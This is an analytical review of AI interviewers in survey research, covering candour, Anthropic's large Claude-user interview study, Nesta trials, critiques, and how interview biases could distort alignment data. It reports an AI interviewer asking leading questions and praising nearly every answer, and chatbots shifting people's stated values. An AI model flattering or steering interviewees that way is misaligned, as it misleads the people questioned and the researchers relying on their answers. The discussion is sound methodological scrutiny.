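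Wuttke and colleagues' comparison is less certain because everyone did the AI interview before the survey. People may have been tired of the subject by then, or may have found the survey easier because they had already thought about migration. The interview may also have changed their survey answers, as happened for immigration in the Ohio State experiment. If so, the survey data don't show what they would have answered without the interview.

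### Which of these studies measured candour

Only one study in this section looked for a gap between what people put on a form and what they told an AI. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Tamme et al., 2026) examined 44 sessions at a global consulting firm in which employees filled in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI by voice. In 20% to 41% of sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, an employee rated something favourably and later raised a substantive concern about it.

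This could mean that employees were franker with the AI than on the form, but there are other explanations. Someone can give a rating of four out of five and still have a serious complaint, and an open text field on the form might have drawn out the same complaint. The survey also always came first, which gave employees time to think of problems. Employees were cautious with the AI too, and how much they softened and limited their criticism depended on how legitimate they thought the firm's listening process was. Employees who might face consequences for what they say seem to hold something back from both the form and the AI.

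| Study | What it measured | Evidence on candour |
|---|---|---|
| Austin and colleagues | Length, number of reasons, satisfaction, changes of opinion | None |
| Barari and colleagues | Detail, experience, agreement with the chatbot's categories | Indirect: people accepted doubtful summaries |
| Geiecke and Jaravel | Length, depth, feeling represented, preferences | Comments from some participants |
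| Wuttke and colleagues | Length, experience, preferences | None |
| Valli | Length, number of themes, experience | Participants' own ratings of their willingness to disclose |
| Tamme and colleagues | Differences between ratings and spoken concerns | Indirect, with no control group |

A better test would be whether people's answers predict their behaviour. Geiecke and Jaravel cite a study by Chopra and Haaland in which people told an AI why they did or didn't invest in shares. Their answers predicted their choices in a follow-up survey eight months later. The answers were therefore informative, although a short form might have predicted the choices just as well.

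Researchers could test candour directly by repeating the experiment that checked graduates' answers against their university records and adding an AI interviewer. Some graduates would answer questions about failing grades on a web form, and others would answer a chatbot that asks what happened. If the chatbot's follow-up questions make people more truthful, fewer of those with a failing grade should deny it. If people learn to avoid the follow-up questions, denials should become more common as the interview goes on.

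## What deployed AI interviews show

The largest collections of AI interviews come from organisations that wanted to use the answers rather than study interviewing. None of these organisations randomly assigned people to a human interviewer or a form, so the results can't show how much the AI changed what people said. They do show what people tell an AI interviewer in ordinary use. In the biggest collections, the AI was asking people about AI on behalf of the company that made it, which is a problem most of the experiments avoided.

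### What professionals said and what Claude users did

Anthropic (2025) first tested its tool, Anthropic Interviewer, on 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdworking platforms: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 from creative occupations and 125 scientists. Each had a 10-to-15-minute typed conversation with a version of Claude about using AI at work. Researchers and the AI had drawn up the interview plan together, starting from instructions that included the researchers' hypotheses about each group.

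In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role as augmentation (working on a task together with the AI), and 35% described it as automation (the AI does the task). The company's separate analysis of Claude conversations found a more even split, with 47% of tasks involving augmentation and 49% automation.

The gap doesn't show that people exaggerated their own part in the work, because the first pair of figures are percentages of people and the second are percentages of tasks. Suppose that 65 out of 100 people work together with AI on 60% of their tasks, that the other 35 do so on 25%, and that everyone has the same number of tasks. If they all describe their main use accurately, 65% will say augmentation, but augmentation will make up only about 48% of the tasks. The whole gap could therefore arise without anyone misreporting their use.

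Anthropic lists several other possible explanations, and most of them are testable.

| Possible explanation | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The professionals and the Claude users were different people | Compare each person's interview with that person's own conversations |
| People rework Claude's output after the chat, so the record looks more automated than the work was | Ask people soon after a chat what they did with the output, and look at the finished document |
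| People use other AI products for other tasks | Ask only about Claude, or study people who use nothing else |
| People see their use as more collaborative than their conversations suggest | Show people their own conversations and have them apply the company's definitions |
| People describe their use in a way that makes them look good | Tell a random half before the interview that researchers will compare their answers with their conversations |

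In the last test, people who had been deliberately understating how much they automate should report more automation once they expect a check. People who sincerely misjudge how they use AI have less reason to change their answers, although the warning might make them think harder. Social desirability bias is plausible here because 55% of the general workforce sample were anxious about AI's effect on their future, and someone who fears being replaced has a reason to describe the AI as an assistant.

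Even if researchers linked interviews to conversations, the conversations would be an imperfect record. Anthropic (2026) describes measuring Claude use, including how much autonomy people give it, by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. If a person's account conflicts with those measures, it may therefore conflict with Claude's interpretation of the transcript rather than with the transcript itself. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) was also reporting that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use AI, because more and more sessions were long tasks that Claude carries out by itself.

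### Telling an AI what colleagues don't know

In the general workforce sample, 69% of people mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. A fact-checker who had heard a colleague say they hated AI told the interviewer, "I don't tell anyone my process". It may seem that people were telling the AI something they hide from others.

But the fact-checker was hiding AI use from colleagues, who can damage a reputation at work. A human researcher can't do that either, so one might have heard the same thing. Without a comparison group, nobody knows whether more or fewer of these people would have mentioned stigma to a human interviewer or on a form. A person can also report that others look down on AI users without revealing anything about their own habits. And all the participants had agreed that Anthropic could publish their transcripts, so anyone with a serious secret had a reason to leave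 it out.

The interviews with creative professionals contain a better sign of candour. All 125 said they wanted to stay in control of their work, as one would expect, but many then acknowledged that the AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas, and a musician began a similar admission with "I hate to admit it". A form that asked only whether they wanted to stay in control would have missed these admissions, but one that also asked who makes the decisions might have drawn them out.

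### Eighty thousand Claude users

Anthropic opened its next interview to Claude users. For a week in December 2025, people who had held a personal Claude account, free or paid, for at least two weeks could see a pop-up inviting them to take part. The 80,508 participants were therefore people who used Claude, noticed the invitation and were willing to spend 10 to 15 minutes on the interview. People who had tried Claude and given up on it were unlikely to see the invitation.

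The interviewer asked participants what they had last used a chatbot for, and then what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand. After follow-up questions about that hope, it asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards it. It asked only after this whether AI could develop in ways that went against their vision or values.

The most common hope was "professional excellence" (18.8%), followed by personal transformation (13.7%), help with managing life (13.5%) and time for family and leisure (11.1%). When asked, 81% said AI had taken a step towards their hope. The most common concerns were that AI is unreliable (26.7%), that it will harm jobs and the economy (22.3%) and that people will lose their autonomy (21.9%). About 11% had no concerns.

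Anthropic concedes that asking about hopes first may have led people to dwell on the positive, and that they may have put less effort into later answers. It also found that people who mentioned a benefit of AI were more likely than others to mention the matching harm. For example, 16% talked about getting emotional support from AI, 12% about becoming emotionally dependent on it, and 22% about at least one of these. The share who mentioned both is therefore

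16% + 12% − 22% = 6%

If the two were unrelated, the figure would be only about 2% (0.16 × 0.12). The company argues that question order can't fully explain such links, because they would then be about equally strong for every topic. But depending on the topic, people mentioned both sides 1.6 to 3 times as often as chance would predict.

The wording of the interview question weakens this argument. The interviewer asked for developments that would be contrary to the person's own vision, which invites people to name the downside of whatever they have just described. That downside is more obvious for someone who hopes for emotional support than for someone who hopes to start a business, so the wording could make the link between hopes and concerns stronger for some hopes than for others. Anthropic could test this by asking a random part of the sample about concerns first, in words that don't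 refer to their hopes.

Claude also did most of the sorting. It was instructed to put each person's hopes into one main category, but it could record several concerns per person. It also rated each person's overall attitude to AI and picked out quotes, which staff then checked for identifying details. Some automation was unavoidable, since one person spending five minutes on each transcript would need more than three years of full-time work to read them all. But if Claude misunderstood someone, the error could affect the result twice, first when it chose a follow-up question and again when it categorized the answer.

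*Six reasons why human-led qualitative research is safe from AI… for now*, from the British innovation foundation Nesta, describes mistakes of this sort. Nesta's researchers used NotebookLM, a Google tool, to analyse interviews, including some that a chatbot had conducted on WhatsApp. When asked how groups differed, it tended to find differences that weren't there, sometimes by treating one person's remark as the view of a whole group. It also sometimes took "not bad" as negative, which a British reader would not. Sorting answers into fixed categories is easier than finding themes, and Claude is a different model, so these errors may be rarer in Anthropic's study. People who hadn't seen how Claude categorised the answers could code 400 random transcripts and estimate how often they agree with it to within about 5 percentage points.

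### From productivity to family

Some people who first talked about productivity went on to talk about family when the interviewer asked what being more productive would make possible. Anthropic reports, for example, that a wish to automate emails turned out to be about having time with family. The company counts people who mainly wanted time for relationships or leisure separately from those who mainly wanted to do better work, so the follow-up question could change a person's category.

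The blog post *anthropic research subject #80,508* includes a transcript of one interview, which shows how such a question can sound. The participant, who develops software, wanted help with research, organising and planning, so that small tasks would stop getting in the way of the work where they add the most value. The interviewer asked, "what does that free you up to actually do?" The word "actually" implies that the first answer was not the real one, and "free you up" implies that the benefit lies outside the tasks themselves.

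The question did not determine the answer, though. This participant didn't mention family or leisure, and said they wanted to be like the conductor of a symphony, directing the work without having to play every instrument. So someone with a firm interest in their work can keep talking about it despite a leading question, while someone with no answer ready may be more likely to mention family, since that is a respectable thing to want more time for.

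Later in the interview, the AI shaped the record more directly. When the participant said they always felt in control using a certain coding tool, the interviewer replied that control seemed really important to them, and a few questions later called it "so central to your vision". The participant accepted this and built on it. It was a reasonable reading of the conductor image, but it was the AI that ranked control so highly. The AI also praised nearly every answer, calling one "beautifully articulated" and another a profound insight.

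Three months later, the participant reread the transcript and wrote that they still wanted to be the conductor. This suggests the interview hadn't just produced a passing opinion. But this is one person, and someone who has just reread their own words and is publishing them is under some pressure to agree with them.

It is also hard to treat the answer to a follow-up question as the deeper truth, because almost anything people want from a tool is a means to something else. If an interviewer keeps asking what a thing is for, a wish for faster invoicing will become a wish for free evenings, then for a happy family, and then perhaps for a good life. Each answer may be sincere, but the category the researcher records depends on when the interviewer stops asking.

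An experiment could show how much the question contributes. Researchers would first ask people to rank what matters to them on a short form, with family somewhere in the list. A couple of weeks later, an AI would interview them and, after they mention productivity, give each person one of three follow-ups at random:

- "Can you say more about that?"
- "What would that let you do?"
- "What would that let you do in your work?"

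Some weeks later, the same people would fill in the form again. If the second question uncovers an existing wish, the people who switch to family should mostly be those who had already ranked it highly. If the question suggests the wish, the share who mention family should depend heavily on the wording, even among people who had ranked it low. If those people then rank family higher on the final form, the interview has changed what they say they want, which is reactivity. Some people would skip the first form, because filling it in could bring family to mind. The experiment would need only a small part of Anthropic's sample. With 2,000 people per question, the margin of error on a difference between two wordings would be about 2 points for an answer that 11% of people give.

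A developer may not learn what a person needs even from a wish that passes this test. One freelance software engineer in France told the interviewer that AI hadn't changed the ratio of work to rest, because people now had to run faster to stay in place. If people spend the time AI saves on more work, a better email tool won't get them home earlier. Accounts of what people have already done are more informative here than answers about a magic wand, because people are describing something that happened, though they may misremember or embellish it. For example, an office worker in Colombia said that AI had let them cook with their mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

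### When the product asks about itself

Three features of these interviews could affect the answers. The interviewer is a version of the product people are discussing, the company that sells it runs the study, and that company may use the answers to improve its models. In the study of Claude users, the AI introduced itself at the start as an interviewer from Anthropic and joked that an AI asking about AI was "a bit self-referential".

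After the test with professionals, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7, and over 99% said they would recommend the format. Some of this may be politeness. People may be kinder to a product when it asks for their opinion, although the original experiment on politeness to computers and its replication had conflicting results. Crowdworkers also have an interest in keeping a client happy. No one rated a human interview or a form for comparison.

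People were willing to criticise AI, and even Claude, when talking to an AI interviewer. One user said Claude had reinforced their mistaken view of their family's problems and should have challenged them more. About one in nine worried that AI is too agreeable. These answers don't show how many people softened a complaint or kept it to themselves out of politeness.

People who know their answers may influence the product have another reason to slant them. In the same study, 11.7% complained that AI is too restricted. Someone who wants fewer refusals and believes the company is listening has a reason to exaggerate the problem. A customer who expects nothing to change has less reason to exaggerate, but also less reason to make an effort. Exaggerated complaints would make answers more negative, so they could hide the effect of politeness in an average.

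Who can see people's answers also matters. Anthropic keeps the contents of interviews for up to five years. Its product and research teams don't see the user's email address or other identifiers when they read an interview directly, but safety staff may review interviews flagged for breaking the company's rules. For sessions after 23 March 2026, the company's terms also mention collecting associated account data. Linking accounts to answers would allow comparisons between what people say and what they do, but it might also make people more guarded.

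The AI asked people not to share anything private, such as health details. Yet the participant who published the transcript described how a chatbot had made a period of stress and illness worse, and other people talked about grief and war. Habit may partly explain this. The participant said the interview felt "no different than chatting with Claude", and people who already confide in Claude may have confided in the interviewer too. Someone who has never used a chatbot might tell the same interviewer much less.

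An outside group could measure the effect of the product by asking people about both Claude and a rival, and randomly assigning each person to be interviewed by Claude or the rival, or to write in an empty text field. If each AI got better reviews when it asked the questions, people would probably be adjusting their answers to the interviewer. To measure the effect of the sponsor, Anthropic and a university could each run half of the interviews with the same model and questions, and tell people truthfully who would receive their answers.

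Independent analysis can reveal whether a company has presented its data too favourably, but it would not remove any politeness towards Claude from people's original answers. In a pilot of a different research tool, Anthropic gave outside researchers aggregated data about Claude use and left them free to publish findings that were inconvenient for the company.

### The same worries on a list

Anthropic's YouGov survey of Americans overlapped with the interviews in late 2025. It helps show how much of the difference in results could come from who answered, though it can't replace a comparison group. The survey gave people a list of 20 possible harms, and Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried" about a harm as worried. In the interviews, people had to raise concerns themselves.

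| Concern | Claude users, AI interview | Americans, survey | Americans who use AI daily at work, survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 22% | 64% | 54% |
| Dependence on AI for thinking | 16% | 56% | 46% |

Frequent AI use can explain only part of the lower figures among Claude users. For each concern, the figure for people who use AI daily at work is only 10 points below the general public's, while the interview figure is about 40 points below. Nationality explains little of the rest. Among North Americans in the interview study, 25% raised jobs and the economy, 29 points below the daily users in the survey.

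Most of that remaining gap probably comes from the format. Survey respondents can easily say they are somewhat worried about an item on a list, whereas interviewees have to think of the worry themselves and consider it worth typing. Politeness towards the interviewer and differences between Claude users and other daily users of AI may also contribute. The comparison can't separate these causes. Asking YouGov respondents who use Claude the interview's open question, with an empty text field for the answer, would remove the effect of the list. Any difference that remained would be a better estimate of what the AI interviewer adds.

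Just 15% of survey respondents trusted AI companies with decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. People who distrust these companies seem less likely to accept an interview invitation from one, so they may be underrepresented. Sponsorship by an AI company could therefore make the results more favourable even if every participant was completely candid.

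### What qualitative researchers object to

Anthropic believes its interviews with Claude users are the largest qualitative study ever conducted. In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) reply that an AI can collect qualitative data, such as text, without doing qualitative research. They use interviews in their own research on digital technologies, and they base their argument on three things they think an AI interviewer lacks.

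They first argue that the AI follows fixed instructions, whereas a human researcher responds to tone and demeanour and changes the questions as the study goes on. This understates what current systems do within a single interview. In the published transcript, the AI went back to a fear the participant had mentioned earlier and asked what it would mean for their identity. The objection is stronger across a whole study. A researcher who hears something unexpected in the tenth interview can ask the next person about it, but an AI that starts every interview from the same instructions will not, unless somebody rewrites them.

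Their next objection concerns what qualitative researchers call *positionality*, which is how a researcher's background and relationship to the people being studied affect the research. Cotter and colleagues point out that someone who grew up poor may find it easier to discuss debt with an interviewer who did too. People might therefore be most open with someone who has been through the same thing, rather than when nobody is there to judge them. But the argument is about the best human interviewer for each person, and most studies can't provide one. An interviewer from a wealthy family might make the same person more guarded than an AI would.

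Finally, they argue that an AI can't be *reflexive*, meaning it can't examine how its own assumptions affect what people tell it and report this to readers. The researchers who set up the AI can do some of this by publishing its instructions and the hypotheses they gave it. Cotter and colleagues note that Anthropic did not specify the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-up questions in its study of Claude users. That makes it hard for outsiders to judge a result like the turn from productivity to family. Anthropic released all the transcripts from the earlier test, so anyone can check them for leading questions.

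One reader answered Cotter and colleagues by asking how else researchers could have interviewed 80,000 people in so many languages. This is a fair point about cost, but researchers don't need 80,000 interviews to learn how people think about AI. Xavier Jaravel, who ran the interviews about meaning in life with Friedrich Geiecke, defends AI interviewers more modestly. He told Fast Company Middle East that in-depth interviews with a selected group are generally more meaningful, and that humans should do them. On this view, an AI interviewer should replace the questionnaire. He also reported that about half of respondents would choose an AI for a similar interview, about 15% would choose a human, and the rest had no preference.

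The two sides therefore disagree more about what to call the method than about the method itself. Much of the criticism would be weaker if Anthropic had described its study as a very large survey with open questions and automatic follow-ups. The objection about undisclosed instructions would remain, because it applies to any survey whose readers can't see the questions.

In the column that Guillaud summarises, the journalist Sarah O'Connor also worries that researchers will be tempted to let an AI read the interviews once it has collected so many. They might then neither hear people nor read what they said, and miss the detail that made interviews worth doing.

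### Talkative users and terse sceptics

Nesta, the foundation whose researchers tested NotebookLM, has also tried AI interviewers. *Can AI drive innovation in qualitative research?* describes almost 200 interviews that Nesta and the British research organisation BIT used a chatbot to conduct within weeks. Some participants felt less pressured and less judged than they would have with a person. But many answers were only a few words long, and the chatbot often failed to follow them up. The researchers thought that a single interview by a human could yield as many insights as dozens by the chatbot, partly because the human interviews lasted two to four times as long.

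Some people treated the interview as a test and looked up answers with a search engine or ChatGPT. This would be awkward to do in front of a person, so privacy made their answers a less accurate measure of what they knew. In a study of how well the public understands a government grant, for example, looked-up answers would make understanding seem better than it is. Feeling unobserved can make it easier for people to admit something embarrassing, but also to hide that they don't know the answer.

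The foundation later considered interviewing parents of young children about subjects like stress and difficult births. Nesta's *Testing AI-powered interviewers with vulnerable groups* reports that five parents in London tried a prototype and generally saw it as a safe and non-judgemental place to share experiences. However, the parents were existing contacts who were keen to help. The researchers also asked them how they would feel about answering such questions, rather than asking about their own experiences, so the parents were predicting how open they would be and could be wrong.

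The results had improved by late 2026, according to Guillaud's summary of O'Connor's column. Mallory Durran, a technology director at Nesta, said some people found it easier to share their experiences when they didn't have to look another person in the eye. The AI could also interview people in the language they were most comfortable with, and non-native English speakers gave much richer answers than in face-to-face interviews.

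It's hard to tell how much of this improvement is due to the AI. People could now reply with voice messages, and in Valli's comparison, spoken answers were more than three times as long as typed ones, though people felt no more willing to open up. A human interviewer who spoke the participants' first language might also have got richer answers. Still, the AI's advantage is real for people who have no such interviewer available, whatever the reason for it.

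People who were sceptical of AI continued to give short or blunt answers, so any study that uses an AI to find out what people think of AI will record sceptics' views least fully. Suppose 30% of a sample are sceptics, and 80% of them worry about surveillance, compared with 40% of everyone else. If the sceptics' answers are so short that only half of the worried ones mention surveillance, while everyone else who is worried does, then 40% of each group will mention it. The study will report that 40% of the sample are worried when the true figure is 52%, and it will miss the 40-point difference between the groups.

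Collecting more interviews wouldn't correct this. Researchers could ask about attitudes to AI on a short form beforehand, then check whether sceptics write less. If so, they could offer a random half of the sceptics a human interviewer and see which worries come up that didn't in the AI interviews.

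## What interview effects do to data used for aligning AI

Companies train AI models partly on *preference data*, which are ratings, choices or statements about what people want. The aim is *alignment*, meaning that a model behaves as people want. If how a question is asked changes people's answers, a model trained on those answers may reflect the change. The size of this effect depends on how the answers reach the model. The most widely used method collects them by having people click buttons, not by interviewing them.

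### From an answer to a model's behaviour

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people see two responses to the same message and pick the better one. The developer trains a separate *reward model* to predict their choices by scoring responses, then trains the main model to produce responses that score highly. The people are usually paid raters, although a chatbot may also ask ordinary users which of two responses they prefer. Both groups answer by clicking a button. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, designing these interfaces is more of an art than a science, because there is little research on how small changes to them affect people's behaviour.

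A developer can also train a model on written principles, often called a constitution, with a language model instead of human raters judging which responses fit the principles better. Two projects built constitutions from people's input without using an AI interviewer. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic describes as the start of the work that led to its interviews, members of the public proposed principles on a website and voted on each other's proposals. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, used text that people had typed into forms. Some of it explained why a rater preferred one response to another, and some described how AI should behave in general. A language model rewrote the text as principles, software grouped similar ones, and the language model summarised each group.

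Two research projects have an AI ask the questions. GATE uses a conversation to learn what one person wants from a system, and the moral graph uses many conversations to find values that could guide a model for everyone. Anthropic has also said that its interviews can help improve Claude's character and training, and it told participants that it would use the findings to improve its models. It didn't describe how it would use interview answers to change a model, so outsiders can't tell how much an interview effect would matter to the result.

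| Method | What people do | Does an AI interview them? | Use of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Pick one of two responses | No | Train a reward model |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Propose principles and vote | No | Form a constitution |
| Grounded Constitutional AI (Bell and colleagues) | Write reasons and general statements | No | Form a constitution, after an AI condenses them |
| GATE | Answer an AI's questions | Yes | Predict the same person's judgments |
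| Moral graph | Discuss a dilemma, edit a summary, judge stories | Yes | Rank values for possible use in training |
| Anthropic's interviews | Discuss hopes and concerns about AI | Yes | Research and, by an unstated process, improving models |

### How GATE asks

GATE stands for generative active task elicitation. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, developed it because people find it hard to spell out what they want. Someone who says they like articles about tennis may follow the professional circuit or may want a better serve. The researchers had GPT-4 question people in one of three ways:

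- making up an example and asking for a verdict, such as whether the person would read a certain article about yoga and mental health
- asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is ethical to steal bread to feed a starving child
- asking open questions, such as which online communities the person takes part in and why

The 388 participants spent up to five minutes answering GPT-4's questions or, for comparison, writing a paragraph about their preferences or labelling examples. They then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict those judgments from their earlier responses. The topics were article recommendations, the ethics of stealing bread, and which email addresses a website should accept.

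The yes-or-no questions gave better predictions than a written paragraph on all three topics. Across all the ways of asking, GATE did better than the paragraph in six of ten comparisons. On stealing bread, the only topic about values, the advantage over the paragraph was not statistically significant.

Li and colleagues describe the goal as making this sum as small as possible:

α × (effort of answering) + β × (disagreement between the person and the model)

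The weights α and β set how much each part counts. The sum treats a person's preferences as fixed, but people judged the new cases after the conversation. If GPT-4's questions had made somebody more tolerant of theft, GPT-4 could have scored well by predicting the more tolerant judgments. An interviewer can therefore appear to understand people's views when it has changed them.

The researchers checked for this by comparing people who had talked to GPT-4 with people who had written a paragraph, and saw no shift in their later judgments. But each combination of method and subject had only 20 to 30 participants, so the margin of error for a single question could exceed 20 percentage points. The check makes a drastic shift unlikely but can't rule out a shift of 5 points.

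Later work has mostly tried to make the questions more efficient. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) traces this work from GATE to STaR-GATE, which trains a model to ask better clarifying questions. *TO-GATE* (2025) adds a penalty for ineffective questions and a component that summarises what the system has learned. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) continually updates a statistical estimate of a person's preferences and uses it to choose the next question.

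TO-GATE and GUIDE, two successors to GATE, both used simulated people, who in GUIDE were investors choosing a portfolio. This makes testing cheap and gives researchers a known set of preferences to recover. But simulated people have no reason to be embarrassed or to flatter the interviewer, so neither paper provides evidence on whether real people answer an AI candidly. Li and colleagues also tried simulated people and found them good stand-ins for real people on questions about articles and email addresses, but not on moral questions.

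### How the moral graph asks

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice, provided it matters to them for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second check reflects a value. They wanted a definition more useful than slogans such as "pro-life" or single words such as "freedom".

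GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should respond to one of three messages, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. When a participant answered with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect, about a time when the participant had lived by that value, or about somebody they admired for it. GPT-4 then used the answers to write a *values card* with a title and a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit until satisfied.

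GPT-4 then wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether each person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers added a link from the first value to the second. The finished moral graph had 85 values and 100 links. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method best known for ranking web pages. A value ranks higher if people judge it wiser than other values, especially high-ranking ones.

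Ranking values with PageRank can bring out expertise that a simple vote would miss. Among participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". It rose towards the top of the PageRank results as more people's judgments came in, but slipped slightly in a vote count.

About 97% of participants ended up with a values card, and 89% felt well represented by the process. This satisfaction is encouraging but doesn't show that the cards were accurate, because people may accept a chatbot's mistaken summaries, as they seem to have done in Barari and colleagues' survey.

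The stories are a bigger concern, because the researchers designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that GPT-4's own biases could affect the result and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They found that participants' judgments were largely consistent, with only one small loop in which values ranked above each other in a circle. But if GPT-4 usually wrote the story in only one direction for each pair of values, loops had little chance to appear. A better test would be to write equally persuasive stories in both directions and show each to a random half of participants. If most people see a gain in wisdom either way, they are responding to the story.

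Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph to future work. They suggest finding the highest-ranked value for each situation and having people or a language model rate how well responses fit it. Alternatively, a reward model could learn directly from the ranking of the values.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) make the moral graph part of a larger plan for companies, markets and governments as well as AI systems. They describe this approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also warn that in long conversations it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have said on their own from what they accepted when a model suggested it. They are criticizing methods that record values as unstructured text, but the problem also applies to values cards, because GPT-4 writes the first version.

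### What a bias does to a reward model

Reward models usually rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns the gap between two responses' scores into the probability that a person prefers one of them:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the scores, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A developer who observes the share *P* of people preferring A can calculate the gap between the scores as ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)).

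Now suppose that the mode makes A look better by *b*<sub>A</sub> and B by *b*<sub>B</sub>. The share in the data becomes

σ[(*r*<sub>A</sub> + *b*<sub>A</sub>) − (*r*<sub>B</sub> + *b*<sub>B</sub>)] = σ[(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) + (*b*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>B</sub>)]

If the interview mode makes people equally generous to both responses, *b*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>B</sub> is zero and the biases cancel. If it makes them more generous to one, the difference is added to the learned gap.

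The two cases below are illustrations with made-up numbers. In the first, response A points out a user's mistake and response B doesn't. People want to seem open to criticism, so more of them say they prefer A than actually do. In the second, A reminds the user to check the AI's answer and B doesn't. Because the AI itself is asking, some people say out of politeness they don't need the reminder.

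| | True share preferring A | Share in the data | True gap | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing out mistakes | 60% | 65% | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Reminder to check | 52% | 47% | 0.08 | −0.12 |

The bias is about 0.2 in both cases. It only exaggerates the first preference, but it reverses the second. Collecting more answers would not correct either result, because they would all share the bias.

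Training can magnify the error. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from the original model. If training works perfectly, it multiplies the odds of giving A rather than B by e<sup>(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)/β</sup>. Suppose β is 0.1 and the original model gave the two responses equally often. The trained model would include the reminder 69% of the time with the true gap, but only 23% of the time with the learned gap.

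For pointing out mistakes, the share would barely change, from 98.3% to 99.8%. An exaggerated preference can still do harm when it competes with another consideration, such as tone. If pointing out the mistake made the response's tone 0.5 worse, the true gap of 0.41 would be too small to justify it, but the learned gap of 0.62 would be large enough.

The moral graph has a similar weakness, although it doesn't use this formula. A link requires majority agreement, so a story persuasive enough to raise agreement from 47% to 52% would create a link. PageRank could then spread the effect to other values.

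Written principles depend more on whether people mention something at all. Bell and colleagues chose the number of groups for general statements so that each group would represent at least three contributions, so a concern that only one or two people were willing to raise might not get its own group.

### What researchers have measured and what they infer

How ratings are collected can affect the models trained on them, but the direct evidence for this comes from forms rather than interviews. In experiments reported in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), people used different versions of a form to label whether tweets were hateful or offensive. The version affected both the labels and the performance of models trained on them.

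In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) influenced people's choices between routes for a vehicle. The rewards stayed the same, with points for collecting coins and reaching a goal, but people's preferences changed when the researchers showed them extra information or trained them to judge routes in a certain way. Changing only the wording of the question also had significant effects in some cases. The researchers conclude that ratings reflect the interface as well as the person. However, they were trying to cause a shift, and choosing a route in a simple game is quite different from judging a chatbot's reply.

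*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines ratings of AI responses and potentially harmful prompts in two existing datasets. Removing the people whose ratings were least consistent reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some of these changes may reflect real disagreement, because people who rate inconsistently may also have different values. But the changes show that results can depend heavily on answers that may not reflect a settled opinion, even when people only have to give a rating.

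An AI interviewer could add other biases, but nobody seems to have measured how such a bias in the interview affects a trained model's behaviour.

**Praise for the system that asks.** People may be polite about an AI that interviews them, which could bias alignment data, but this is an inference. Experiments on politeness to computers have conflicting results, and Anthropic mentions only as a possibility that people answered differently because an AI was asking them about AI. Under the Bradley–Terry model, politeness towards a chatbot should cancel out when people compare two of its responses, because it helps both equally. It won't cancel out if they compare the chatbot with a rival, rate it on a scale or discuss whether it should change.

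People may also adjust their answers because they know a model will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach a system a norm they thought it should follow. Such answers are useful for learning how people think an AI should behave, but misleading if the developer takes them for what people would do or enjoy.

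**Values nudged towards the AI's.** Researchers have measured a shift in people's stated values, but its effect on alignment data is inferred. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 Americans to advise people facing real dilemmas. Most participants discussed one of the dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read fixed considerations written by AI. The chatbots had instructions, which didn't name any values, to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value.

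People who had talked with a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than the control group did on a standard values questionnaire immediately afterwards. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot, and came mainly from values such as achievement and power. By the next dilemma, which people handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The advice people wrote after chatting also repeated some of the words and ideas from their own conversations.

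The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had about 50 people. The three chatbots were also compared with the same control group, so if that group was unusual, all three could seem to push people the same way. But if the result holds, an AI interviewer that asks about values at the end of a conversation could record a priority that people no longer report soon afterwards, and a developer might then train a model on that priority for years.

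**Unequal candour across groups.** Researchers have measured differences in candour between groups in surveys, such as the Pew experiment in which white and Black respondents' answers moved in opposite directions. The effect on alignment data is inferred. A bias in only one group can reverse an overall preference. Suppose half of users trust AI companies, and 40% of them want a reminder to check answers. Among the rest, 64% want it, so the overall figure is 52%. If the distrustful users hold back and only 54% of them say they want it, the overall figure falls to 47%. Training a separate model for each group wouldn't solve this, because the distrustful users' model would still learn from the wrong answers.

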